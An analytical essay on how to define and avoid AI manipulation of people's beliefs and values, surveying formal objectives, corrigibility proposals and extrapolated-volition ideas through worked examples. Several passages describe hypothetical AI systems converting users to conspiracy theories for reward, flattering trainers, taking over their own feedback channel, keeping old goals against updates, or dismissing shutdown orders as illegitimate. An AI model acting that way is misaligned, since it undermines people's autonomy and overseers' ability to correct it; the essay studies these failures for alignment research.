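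| Wording | Her decision | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival figure only | Yes | 10 | 4 |
| Fatality figure only | No | 4 | 4 |
| Both figures | No | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

The ordinary AI gives the survival figure, and she agrees. The path-specific AI gives both figures, although it also knows that she will then refuse. If the survival figure were the default, the last column would read 10, 10 and 11, and the path-specific AI would still give both figures. So in this case it is possible to build the AI Armstrong asked for, one that knows its influence and disregards it.

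Without the extra point for understanding, the three wordings would tie, and the AI would have no reason to explain the odds well or to tell Tonya anything at all. Advice does most of its good through the decisions of the people who receive it. An AI that gets no credit for those decisions loses the usual reason to advise people carefully, so its designers have to supply another.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is blocking the short route, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, which gives 0, and then takes the short route for a total of 10. A path-specific agent evaluates the same plan as if the person were still there, so the short route is blocked and gives 0. It therefore takes the long route and gets 1.

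If the person falls into the river for some other reason, however, the path-specific agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the agent adapts to changes that it didn't cause on purpose. This behavior is less attractive when the delicate thing is someone's mind, because the agent doesn't aim to harm the person but also has no reason to undo harm from other causes. If Irving had frightened Tonya about surgery, an adviser with this objective would take her fear as given and gain nothing by calming her.

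### Changing people without trying to

An AI with no incentive to change people may still change them. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others pull them in many directions. The beliefs of someone who gets most of their information from a single AI may be less stable.

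Farquhar and colleagues' own experiment shows what happens without stability. They used a simulated recommender system, built by other researchers, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The system gets a reward of 1 for every click, users who click become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful systems replace the least successful, which favours systems that have made their users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues changed the scores used to choose which systems to copy. One version calculated them as if users' interests had never changed, and another as if those interests had changed only as much as they would under random recommendations.

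Across 100 runs, users' interests drifted less than they did with ordinary scoring, and the systems predicted clicks about as well. But the interests still drifted, because removing the incentive removed only the drift it had caused. Even completely random recommendations moved interests a little, and accurate ones moved them faster because an accurate system shows people the same topics more often.

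Suppose the articles that a person finds most interesting, given their present outlook, would also radicalise them. A system that aims only to show people interesting articles will radicalise this person, even though it gains nothing from the result. The AI that gives every patient the survival figure because it is clearer raises a milder version of the same problem. It isn't aiming at anyone's consent, but more people will have operations because of it. If manipulation consists in aiming at a person's choice, neither system manipulates anybody. That seems right as a use of the word. But for people who want to run their own lives, an unaimed influence that reaches everyone may matter more than an aimed one that reaches a few.

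The calculation also requires the AI's designers to know what Tonya would have decided under the default, and what would have followed if she had decided that while the AI did something else. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments generally can't reveal such quantities for effects more than one step ahead, so designers need a simulation or extra assumptions. A hospital can try different wordings on different patients, but it can't find out how Tonya would have responded to each. A superintelligence might be able to simulate her well enough, but its designers would then be relying on its account of what she would have chosen without its influence.

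### The do-nothing baseline

Someone also has to choose the default, or baseline, which is the course of events to which an AI's influence is compared. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set it. Designers can simulate how the delicate part would develop under a policy they trust, use a rule of thumb for how it tends to change on its own, or freeze it in its present state. Freezing is reasonable for a ten-minute conversation about surgery, but it makes little sense for an AI that will interact with people for decades, because their views would have changed in that time anyway.

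Max Harms, who works on corrigible AI, used a baseline for a stricter purpose in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024), an attempt to define corrigibility mathematically. A path-specific AI is free to change people as long as it gains nothing by doing so. Harms's formula penalises any difference between what a person values, given what the AI does, and what they would have valued had it done nothing. He offered this as a stopgap because he didn't know how to separate good changes from bad ones. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* recounts that he conceded the penalty would discourage the AI even from talking about the history of philosophy.

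Steven Byrnes, who wrote that essay, thought the stopgap was worse than Harms had admitted, since even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms answered in the discussion below the essay that the penalty applies to changes in what people value for its own sake, not to changes in their plans. If an AI tells him that the shop is closed, he will give up his plan to go there, and the penalty doesn't apply. But the AI shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. He added that the day before, while driving home through a small town, he had learned that an accident had closed the road and had taken a detour. The news changed his route but not his wish to be at home. Byrnes then added a note to the essay saying that he might have overstated his criticism.

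The distinction is an improvement because it lets an AI give people directions, prices and weather forecasts without penalty. It is harder to apply to the pig example. If Tonya already cares about animals but doesn't know how farmers keep pigs, she may learn this from a harrowing story and stop eating pork without any change in her values. If she doesn't care about animals, the same story may make her start caring. To know which will happen, the AI has to know exactly what she values now, and she may never have decided whether she cares about pigs.

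A penalty on changed values also misses manipulation that works through beliefs. Irving's lie that the garden soil is toxic changes Tonya's plan for the vote but not her values. James argued Jacques out of his belief in God in order to inherit his fortune, and he didn't need to change Jacques's values to do it. Another participant in the discussion drew the same line as Harms and thought honesty was enough to safeguard predictions and plans. Honesty would rule out Irving's lie, but not James's argument or the true reports that led someone to choose the worse of two options.

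The baseline itself may be bad for the person. If Irving would have spent the year influencing Tonya with or without an AI, then what she "would have valued had the AI done nothing" already reflects his influence. An AI that protected her from him would move her away from the baseline and be penalised for it. Harms partly addresses this by allowing the AI to tell the pig stories if they counteract some other pressure and so keep the person closer to the baseline. Suppose the AI books Tonya a holiday on a pig farm, and the farmer's talk hardens her towards animals. The AI could then tell her stories until she cared about pigs as much as she would have if she had stayed at home. But the exception covers only pressures that wouldn't have reached her without the AI, and Irving's would have.

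Byrnes considers replacing this baseline with the conclusions a person would reach after ideal reflection, so the question becomes what people would endorse.

### Which Bob should the AI listen to?

The do-nothing baseline also appears in the most thorough formal study of the problem, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). The paper begins with an example in which Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order her a burger, so the assistant has to go against either her earlier request or her later one.

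Researchers usually model an AI's task as a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge what the AI does. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ. The person as they are now and the person they might become can therefore score the same step differently. On their definition, an AI influences someone if the probabilities of that person's future cognitive states differ from what they would be if the AI did nothing.

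Their main example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. In his natural state Bob scores each showing at −100. Once converted, he scores each one at +100. If the AI does nothing, he goes back to his natural state, and we can count that as 0. Now suppose the AI is trying to maximise the sum of the scores that Bob gives at the time. If it shows him conspiracy theories for *n* steps in a row, the total is

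−100 + 100(*n* − 1) = 100(*n* − 2).

The AI breaks even after two steps and is ahead from the third, so it will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems have roughly this objective when developers use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Scoring everything by Bob's final judgement instead, on the grounds that people often judge better in hindsight, makes things worse, because the −100 disappears and converting him raises the score even over a single step. According to Carroll and colleagues, the standard way of training chatbots resembles this objective, since people compare the answers after reading them. A chatbot can get high ratings by persuading people that its answers are good, which may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

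Scoring everything by Bob's initial judgement protects him if he starts out in his natural state. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, and will convert him back if he comes to his senses by chance. Scoring by initial judgement can also give the AI a reason to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. His AI motivates him to become one. He hates the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him to write because the earlier Derek wanted to be a poet.

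Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converting Bob pays from the third step |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Bob's earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks Bob in and makes Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | What the person's would have been at each moment without the AI | The AI can't help anyone to judge better than that, and it may still push Derek into poetry |
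| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the AI leaves the way their judgement develops unchanged | Often allows the AI to do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | The AI is less capable and may still choose clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | The designers have to know which version is correct |
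| ParetoUD | Every version that the person could become | Often allows only doing nothing |

No choice of planning horizon removes every incentive for an AI to influence people. The myopic objective rules out influence that takes many steps, but a short-sighted AI will still use clickbait, which wins the next click and loses the user's trust later. An AI that plans further ahead can take that loss into account, which was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons. But Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with two possible cognitive states, an AI that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change a person if the change raises the average score in the long run.

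ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. ("UD" stands for unambiguous desirability.) The AI may follow a policy π only if

expected score of π by θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing by θ, for every θ the person could reach.

Among the policies that pass, it picks one where no other passing policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. The AI may change people, but only in ways that every version of them would accept as at least as good as having no AI. This would allow a tutor to teach a pupil something the pupil wants to know and will be glad to have learned. The rule forbids converting Bob because natural Bob objects, and it would also forbid talking him out of his conspiracy theories if converted Bob objected as strongly. In cases like Bob's, only an AI that does nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues accept this and remark that, if no action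 is unambiguously good, perhaps nobody should build the system.

Their most telling observation is that you can't tell from the scores in Bob's example that anything has gone wrong. Suppose the example were about piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob were a boy who hates each lesson until he has learned to play and loves each one after that. The scores could be exactly the same, and many parents would want the AI to go ahead. A rule based only on the scores therefore can't distinguish the bad change from the good one.

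Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows exactly how each version of a person judges things and how each action would change them, so better prediction wouldn't remove the difficulty. Their cases are tiny and invented. They prove that each objective can fail, but give little evidence of how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without any theory of whose judgement counts. They also note that people in their model can't directly express a view about being changed. Alice can like or dislike burgers, but she can't say that she minds an AI changing her taste for them.

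Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, addresses the related problem of an AI that tries to keep an old goal. Most goals are easier to achieve if nobody changes them, so an assistant pursuing Alice's first request has a reason to resist her second. Hudson gives a method for modifying a goal so that it provides no incentive to avoid shutdown or "proper goal updates", including those that reflect a change in what people want. This would help with lock-in, since the assistant would no longer gain by keeping Alice from revising her instructions. Its developers would still have to decide whether an update is proper when it comes from Bob after the AI has converted him.

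### Can an indifferent AI explain anything?

A more radical way to remove the incentive is to build an AI that has no stake in what happens. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the organisation LawZero, proposes this, starting from theoretical arguments that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself and seek power. A predictor with no such goals would gain nothing by swaying Tonya, but it might also gain nothing by making sure she understood its prediction.

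Byrnes thinks the approach fails here. He grants that it matches ordinary intuitions well, since people trust information more if nobody selected it to make them want something. But he thinks advanced AI's most important job is to work out true things that people don't yet know, especially about making superintelligence safe, and to explain them. He argues that an AI can't explain something new and unintuitive to a person without caring whether the person ends up understanding it. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused, thinks of a better example and tries again. This is optimisation aimed at the listener's beliefs, and because beliefs and desires are entangled, it also affects what the listener will want.

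Byrnes wants an AI that is like a "disagreeable nerd" who can't bear to leave people confused. One participant in the discussion pointed out that a sincere conspiracy theorist behaves the same way, and asked how either could tell from the inside which one he was. An AI that works hard to be understood is valuable if it is right, but its persistence makes the damage worse if it is wrong.

Another participant suggested that the AI should try to get people to understand the evidence and arguments, but not to reach a particular conclusion. If it discovered a powerful argument that some AI system was misaligned, it would keep explaining until people understood it fully. If they then dismissed the argument out of prejudice, the AI would not try to work around the prejudice. The scores in Tonya's case already work this way, with one point for understanding the odds and none for saying yes.

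This answers most of Byrnes's objection. A good explainer can do everything he describes without preferring that the listener reach a particular verdict. People can also understand a view without agreeing with it, as when a historian accurately explains a heresy they don't believe. This is less likely when the argument is very strong. Someone who says they follow every step of a proof but reject the theorem has probably misunderstood a step. An AI that is sure of its argument may therefore take disagreement as a sign of confusion and keep explaining until the person stops disagreeing. To prevent this, its makers could have it ask people to restate the argument, and stop explaining once they can. The drawback is that people will sometimes understand a true warning, reject it and suffer the consequences.

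The suggestion also does not settle which arguments the AI should explain, so the AI could still make up Tonya's mind for her by explaining only those in favour of the car park.

A third participant would deal with this by limiting when the AI may aim at people's beliefs. It could do so only on questions people have asked it about, and only "myopically", meaning without regard to what they will do with the answer. Suppose a company is writing the document that sets out how its next AI should behave. Its present AI could help the staff understand the relevant considerations, but it couldn't choose its explanations for their effect on the final text. If it thought the staff were about to make a mistake, it could leave a note explaining why, but it couldn't frame the discussion to steer them to a different decision. In the participant's view, the AI might sometimes volunteer advice with later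 consequences in mind, as long as it did so openly, without pushing hard, and with arguments a human could follow.

The participant admitted that this would reduce quality somewhat, but thought that answering people's questions in this way would still help a great deal. It would suit Tonya's conversation with her doctor's AI, where she has a question the AI can answer. It suits Byrnes's purpose less, because people often don't know enough to ask about the most important discoveries. The permission to leave a note matters most in those cases, but it is also the vaguest part of the proposal, since a superintelligence might change a person's mind with a very short note.

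One way to help check whether an AI is keeping to such limits, also suggested in the same discussion, is to ask whether an observer could predict how a conversation will end without knowing anything about the listener. If an AI wants the world to be full of pink ponies, it will adjust its arguments to each listener so that everyone, including people who hate horses, ends up in favour of pink ponies. If the AI is giving honest counsel, the ending depends on what the listener is like and cares about. A predictable ending doesn't prove manipulation, because a good arithmetic teacher also brings every pupil to the same answer, and the participant who proposed the test expected people to converge sometimes when they get enough good advice. The test works best for questions on which people's values differ, such as whether to keep a garden. If an adviser's clients all reach the same decision on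 such a question, that is a reason to suspect manipulation.

These limits all apply to one part of what an AI wants, and it will probably want other things too. The participant who proposed answering only the questions people ask shared Byrnes's worry that an AI's other goals could gradually weaken such rules. An AI that cared how Tonya voted might look for questions whose honest answers favoured its side and arrange for her to ask them.

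## Manipulation as influence a person would not endorse

The scores Carroll and colleagues gave Bob fit equally well a man whom an AI turns into a conspiracy theorist and a boy learning the piano. Most people would say the cases differ because Bob, if he could judge properly, would approve of the piano lessons but not of the conspiracy theories. On this view, manipulation is influence that a person would not endorse. To apply the definition, we have to decide when the person judges the influence and in what state of mind.

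### Approval before and after

A person's approval after being influenced proves very little about whether the influence was manipulative. Byrnes points out in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that a brainwashed person will by definition be very happy to have been brainwashed. Anyone who changes a person thoroughly enough also changes what that person thinks of the change, so the worst manipulation would most easily pass a test of later approval. In the discussion below the essay, the AI researcher Abram Demski gives the example of heroin. Many people refuse it even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust the judgment of their addicted future selves.

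Byrnes thinks the judgement should ideally come beforehand. This would protect people from heroin, but it would also keep them from much of what they might learn. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Some would have been horrified that the federal government had abolished slavery, and he thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If every change of outlook had needed their approval in advance, many would never have happened. We are glad they did, but that is approval after the fact, so it can't settle the question either.

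Approval beforehand can also be too generous. People who agree to therapy or coaching sometimes decide later that the therapist or coach manipulated them.

### What Fred would want

The remaining option is to ask what a person would approve of under ideal conditions. Yudkowsky's essay gives the best-known account of this in writing on AI. He proposed it as a goal for the first superintelligence, not as a definition of manipulation, but others have since used it as both.

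Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, as opposed to his decision.

Yudkowsky would consult a Fred who knew more, thought faster, was more the person he wishes he were, and had grown up further with other people. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, when in fact he hates Steve and made up that reason. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. An AI that could see all this would conclude that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the idea.

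Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI extrapolates every person's wishes and acts where the results agree. A strong and settled wish of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60 percent, so agreement isn't a simple majority vote.

Yudkowsky saw that this reasoning could excuse a great deal of meddling. He defines the "distance" of an extrapolation as how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Between friends he allows only short distances. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that, because people are bad at working out what others would want and too fond of interfering. He would let an AI act on longer distances, but mainly to prevent things. Suppose people's very distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand. The AI should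 probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have, but it shouldn't fill their lives with cheesecake. Within days of writing these rules, Yudkowsky had doubts about building them in from the start, because they might make it too hard for people to replace his design with a better one.

### Counsel that leads towards reflection

Byrnes considers turning this into a test for manipulation, based on the conclusions a person would eventually reach alone, with infinite time and good circumstances for thinking. An AI gives counsel if it pushes the person towards those conclusions, and it manipulates them if it pushes them away. Under this test, an AI can teach people things without manipulating them, which would not be possible if the test compared the result with what would have happened had the AI done nothing.

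This definition also handles some cases that defeated simpler ones. In one case, true reports about option B led a person to choose option A, which was worse. With unlimited time, the person would have investigated A too, so the reporter pushed them away from their considered view. Similarly, if Jacques would have found reasons to live without God after thinking for longer, James manipulated him by stopping at the point that suited James.

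The test has a gap because it depends on where an influence leads and not on how it works. Suppose Tonya would favour the car park if she thought about it long enough. Irving's lie that the garden soil is toxic then pushes her towards her own considered conclusion, so it counts as counsel under the test. A defender could answer that Tonya, on reflection, would also object to being lied to, and that this objection should count. That seems right, but her idealised self must then judge the method as well as the result.

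Yudkowsky had a related worry about his own proposal, that an AI that had worked out people's volition would hurt them if it argued with them or even showed them its reasoning. He thought people should invent their own philosophies, because otherwise they might one day find that asking the AI was their only way to learn what they want. So an AI could damage people's ability to think for themselves by telling them, correctly and honestly, what they were going to conclude.

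### Reflection with several endings

The test also assumes that a person's reflection would eventually settle on a conclusion. Byrnes doubts this, and wonders whether a person with infinite time to reflect would go mad. He also asks how many people would end up with true beliefs, and whether an AI guided by their eventual conclusions would let them correct it in the meantime. Another participant in the discussion thinks that people have contradictory desires that can't be coherently extrapolated.

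Yudkowsky expected some trouble of this kind. He uses "spread" for cases where a person's volition is unpredictable and "muddle" for cases where it contradicts itself, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. In his view, when the confusion is too great, a young AI should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. He also accepted that extrapolation might have several stable endings, each the best by its own standards, and that something as small as a bird outside the programmers' window could determine which one is reached. This did not trouble him much, provided that people ended up somewhere good.

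That is a reasonable attitude towards a goal for the world, but it causes difficulties for a test of manipulation. Suppose Tonya would become a passionate defender of gardens if she read about ecology first, and of cheap parking if she read about household budgets first. Either way, she would eventually read everything and be content with her view. An AI that wants the car park gives her the material on budgets first. It can call this counsel, because it has pushed her towards a conclusion that she could reach through reflection. An AI that wants the garden could give her the material on ecology first and make the same claim.

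One participant compares the AI to a translator guiding a busload of strangers around Italy. The country is large and the trip is short, so there is no single route they all really want, even if the translator can read their minds. The AI could limit itself to conclusions that all the endings share, and Yudkowsky wants it to leave options open where people's futures diverge. But Tonya has to read one of the books first, and an AI that knows how each reading order would affect her can't give her the books without favouring one side.

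Another participant proposes combining the values a person would reach along different possible paths. Some paths involve brainwashing and shouldn't count, so the proposal uses the combined values to judge which paths are legitimate. Those paths in turn shape the combined values, and the two are adjusted until they agree. The idea is ingenious, but the participant doesn't show that only one such agreement is possible.

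### Trusting a future opinion

Demski starts from single changes of mind rather than from the endpoint of reflection. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, he asks when it makes sense to trust an opinion one doesn't yet hold. He builds on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which concerns how a person's present beliefs should fit the beliefs they expect to have later, not thinking for a long time.

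Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, states it in terms of probabilities. Let P(*A*) be how likely Tonya now thinks some claim *A* is, and let *p*ₜ(*A*) be how likely she will think it is at a later time *t*. The principle is

P( *A* | *p*ₜ(*A*) = *x* ) = *x*.

In words, if she supposes that she will later give *A* a probability of *x*, then on that supposition she should give it a probability of *x* now. It follows that her present belief should equal the average of her possible future beliefs, with each one weighted by how likely she thinks it is:

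P(*A*) = Σ *x* · P( *p*ₜ(*A*) = *x* ).

Suppose Tonya is waiting for a second opinion on her operation. She thinks she is equally likely to come away 90 percent sure or 30 percent sure that the operation is safe. Then she should be 60 percent sure today.

Van Fraassen argues for a more general version with the example of a weather forecaster who gives a 50 percent chance of rain on the evening news. Someone studies the forecaster's methods and finds that the morning forecast will be below 20 percent whatever data come in overnight. Something is clearly wrong with the evening forecast, because if the forecaster already knows he will lower his estimate, he should have lowered it already.

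The principle has exceptions. Ulysses knows that when he hears the sirens he will believe that steering towards the rocks leads to happiness, and he is right not to believe it beforehand. Demski wouldn't defer to himself a year from now about what he had for lunch yesterday, because he would have forgotten. He also makes exceptions for being drunk, exhausted, or asleep and dreaming. The law makes similar exceptions. For example, a contract that someone signs while drunk may not bind them.

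*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects six kinds of counterexample. In one, a drug makes people 99 percent sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Knowing that you are about to take it is no reason to believe that you can fly. In another, you are eating spaghetti but know that you will later forget this meal and remember only that you have spaghetti one evening in ten. You shouldn't now be only 10 percent confident that you are eating spaghetti.

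The most useful of the six for thinking about manipulation concerns a magician called Persi, whom you are 90 percent sure knows how a fair coin has landed. Persi is so eloquent that he can make you completely certain that he knows. Suppose he reports the result truthfully if he knows it and guesses if he doesn't. If he says "heads", the probability that he is right is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95.

Suppose you judge, before a man speaks, that his statement would justify 0.95 confidence in a claim, but his eloquence will raise your confidence to 1. We can roughly picture manipulation of beliefs as the gap between the confidence someone leaves you with and the confidence you judged beforehand that their words would justify, which here is 0.05.

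Van Fraassen doesn't think such cases refute his principle. He would not count what a hypnotist has planted in someone as that person's opinion. He also thinks that someone who has warning of a bad influence should answer that they will take care to change their mind only for good reasons. This is sensible advice about a drug with a known effect, but it offers less protection against a superintelligence, which might not give any warning.

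Briggs instead limits the principle to people who are certain that they will receive true evidence and update on it correctly. This excludes the cases of the drug, the forgotten spaghetti and Persi. It can still allow influence through selected true facts, unless the listener also considers why someone chose to tell them those facts.

### An AI that trusts its trainers too much

Demski applies all this to an AI whose developers keep retraining it. Suppose the AI follows the reflection principle without exceptions, so that it fully trusts whatever it will believe after future training. This has the great advantage that the AI can act on corrections it predicts before its trainers make them. If it predicts that on Wednesday they will teach it that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it will shut down on Tuesday.

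But the AI can influence what the trainers will say. Suppose it can either explain a decision to them plainly or flatter them into agreeing with it. If it explains, there is an 80 percent chance that they will later judge that explaining was right. If it flatters them, there is a 99 percent chance that they will be pleased enough to judge that flattery was right. An AI that trusts all future feedback therefore concludes that flattery is more likely to be right, and it flatters them. By the same reasoning, it might take over the feedback system and send itself praise. Its mistake is to treat any later approval as evidence that it acted rightly, and it can make this mistake without reasoning dishonestly.

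Now suppose the AI discounts feedback that it has corrupted. It ignores the verdict of trainers it has flattered and instead estimates whether trainers it hadn't flattered would approve of the flattery. If there is only a 5 percent chance that they would, it compares 5 percent with 80 percent and explains the decision plainly. Demski describes an "envelope of legitimacy" around the situations in which feedback is still worth having. The AI gains nothing from a plan that leaves the envelope, because it doesn't believe the conclusions it would reach there.

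He calls trustworthy feedback and reasoning "legitimate", and distinguishes this from what people endorse. Endorsement is a person's estimate of which reasoning is legitimate, so an AI that maximised endorsement would probably find some trick that people endorse by mistake.

A discounting AI has to decide which of its trainers' judgements to ignore, and this gives it a way to escape their control. Demski says it would accept shutdown and other corrections unless there were real signs of illegitimacy. If a rival company's chatbot had talked some of the trainers into shutting the AI down, the AI might reasonably think their order doesn't count. But it might also wrongly dismiss an order from trainers who had merely read a persuasive article. Demski accepts that an AI could make this mistake, and says its developers would then have got the training wrong.

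He has also sketched a way to train such an AI. People trust slow ways of changing their minds, such as years of argument and research. An AI can think fast, but people don't yet have the same trust in its thinking, so developers could train it to predict where the slow methods would lead. Manipulating people would spoil the process the AI was trying to predict, so it would avoid manipulation for the same reason that many people avoid hard drugs. Byrnes replied that "legitimate" was probably a better word than "not manipulating" for what people want here, but still not a precise definition. He also didn't know how to give such an abstract goal to the kind of AI he works on, which would learn in a way similar to the human brain.

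### How much "legitimate" has to cover

Demski doesn't expect a short definition. He lists dozens of things that can make reasoning more trustworthy:

- The argument is logically valid, with few assumptions.
- Nobody produced it with a particular conclusion in mind.
- It stands up to attempts to disprove it.
- People who might object have had a chance to do so.
- For some kinds of decision, a fair trial or a democratic vote produced it.

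Some of these can conflict, as when an argument convinces most people but not the experts. He thinks legitimacy may be complex in the way human values are, though he assumes this for practical purposes and would welcome a simple theory. He leaves some questions open, including what counts as manipulating a human. He explains why an AI that understood manipulation would have no reason to manipulate people, but the AI still has to learn what manipulation is.

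An AI doesn't have to understand legitimacy perfectly at the start if its errors tend to shrink. Demski hopes that an AI with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy would work with people to improve it. He admits that legitimacy is "certainly fragile along specific dimensions", since an AI that avoided all but a few ways of manipulating people could easily cause a catastrophe. His hope therefore depends on a measure of how accurate the AI's initial idea must be, which he doesn't have.

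A commenter on *Legitimate Deliberation* thought the deeper problem was that people have conflicting ideas of good reasoning, which lead to different conclusions. Secular teachers and religious parents may each see their own way of forming a child's mind as legitimate. If an AI started from either view and improved it by that view's own standards, it might never arrive at the other. The commenter advised continuing to make choices that seem legitimate at the time, without demanding a guarantee.

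### Asking all the people one might become

One proposal doesn't require the AI to recognise manipulation. It appears in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an Alignment Research Center report on how to train an AI to report honestly what it knows. The report aims only for honest answers to questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. Such an AI could tell Tonya whether she will have eaten by tomorrow night. It might not be able to tell her whether the world will be good in a thousand years, or whether a conversation will manipulate her.

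They suggest a chain to get from small questions to large ones. Tonya can't judge the distant future, but she can compare two versions of herself tomorrow, one who got dinner and one who didn't, and choose which should decide for her. That Tonya chooses the next, and so on, until someone much wiser judges what the AI should do today. The AI predicts all these choices. At any point Tonya can pick another person, or a machine, if she trusts them more. Small mistakes could add up, but people already run this risk whenever they make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow.

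This is close to extrapolated volition, but it moves forward one ordinary day at a time instead of jumping to an idealized self. Its weak point is that tomorrow's Tonya can check that she has eaten and that nobody has shot her, but not that nobody has subtly changed her mind. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine a ten-second advertisement for paperclips, chosen by a brilliant marketer. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing in those five years looks wrong to the viewer, who at the end of them approves of the result.

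Their solution relies on such manipulation being rare unless someone carefully selects for it. Before seeing any advertisement, the viewer had no strong preference among a great many possible ones. The AI should therefore consult all the people the viewer could have become. Almost all of them would think a world full of paperclips was a bad outcome, and only the one who saw that particular advertisement would like it.

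A participant in the discussion of Byrnes's essay, who was not confident of having the details right, sums up the rule roughly as follows. The AI takes an action only if the person's long-term future selves, across all the actions it could take, on the whole approve of it. Write *s*(*b*, *a*) for how much Tonya would approve of action *a* if she had become the person that action *b* leads to, and *w*(*b*) for the weight given to that person, with all the weights adding up to 1. Approval afterwards looks only at *s*(*a*, *a*), the verdict of the person whom the action itself creates. The new rule looks at

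Σ *w*(*b*) · *s*(*b*, *a*), summed over every available action *b*.

Say there are 1,000 possible advertisements and one of them converts her. The converted Tonya scores that advertisement at +1. The others ask the AI what the world would be like if she had seen it, learn that it would be full of paperclips, and score it at −1. With equal weights the result is

(1 − 999) / 1,000 = −0.998,

so the AI doesn't show it. Neither Tonya nor the AI had to work out how the advertisement would have changed her mind.

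Equal weights matter because weights that followed the real probabilities could let the advertisement pass the test. If a company had already bought every screen in the city, that advertisement might be by far the most likely one for Tonya to see, and more than half the total weight could then fall on the converted Tonya. Christiano, Cotra and Xu recognize this danger and do not treat what would happen by default as safe, because someone may already have arranged it.

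Averaging can also go wrong when nobody is manipulating anyone. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine that people stay sane only in a certain kind of air, and that in most other mixtures they slowly lose their minds without noticing. If the AI averages over all the mixtures, the sane people are outnumbered, and madness looks like the correct result of reflection. Christiano, Cotra and Xu would override the average where one situation is most like the conditions to which humans are adapted. That works for air, but education is harder. A pupil who has had one unusually good teacher may also be outnumbered by the other people she could have become. The average is less likely to discount what she learned if the others would eventually learn it by other routes.

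### Cats, dogs and the choice of weights

The same participant worked through a case in which nobody has bad intentions and no answer is obviously right. An AI can give someone experiences that make them care more about cats or more about dogs. Early experiences matter most, so the first shifts the balance by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and the one in position *t* by 1/2^*t*. Shifts towards cats are positive and shifts towards dogs are negative.

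If the AI can do as it likes, it has great power. It can choose only experiences that favour cats, and the total will approach

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

By choosing others, it can bring the person anywhere between −1 and +1. Order matters too. A charming cat followed by a charming dog gives 1/2 − 1/4 = +1/4, and the reverse order gives −1/4.

Now the AI has to consult every version of the person that its choices could produce. If each experience is equally likely to favour either animal, then after two experiences there are four equally likely versions, at −3/4, −1/4, +1/4 and +3/4. After many experiences they are spread evenly between −1 and +1. Their average and midpoint are both 0, so the person should stay where they started, and the AI has almost no room to push them toward either animal.

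This result comes from assuming equal chances. If each experience has a probability *q* of favouring cats, the average is 2*q* − 1, so with *q* at 0.6 the person should end up at +0.2. One person might arrive at 0.6 by counting the films about each animal, while another might insist on treating the two species equally, and the rule doesn't determine who is right.

The choice matters even more if there is a single powerful experience that shifts the person by a full 1 towards cats, and none that favours dogs. The average is then simply the weight on having the experience. The participant describes three ways of setting it, to which the last two figures here are illustrations:

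| How to set the weights | Weight on having the experience | Average shift towards cats |
|---|---|---|
| Count "has it eventually" and "never has it" equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Give it less weight because arranging it would be complex and strange | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Give it more weight because preventing it would be complex and strange | 0.9 | 0.9 |

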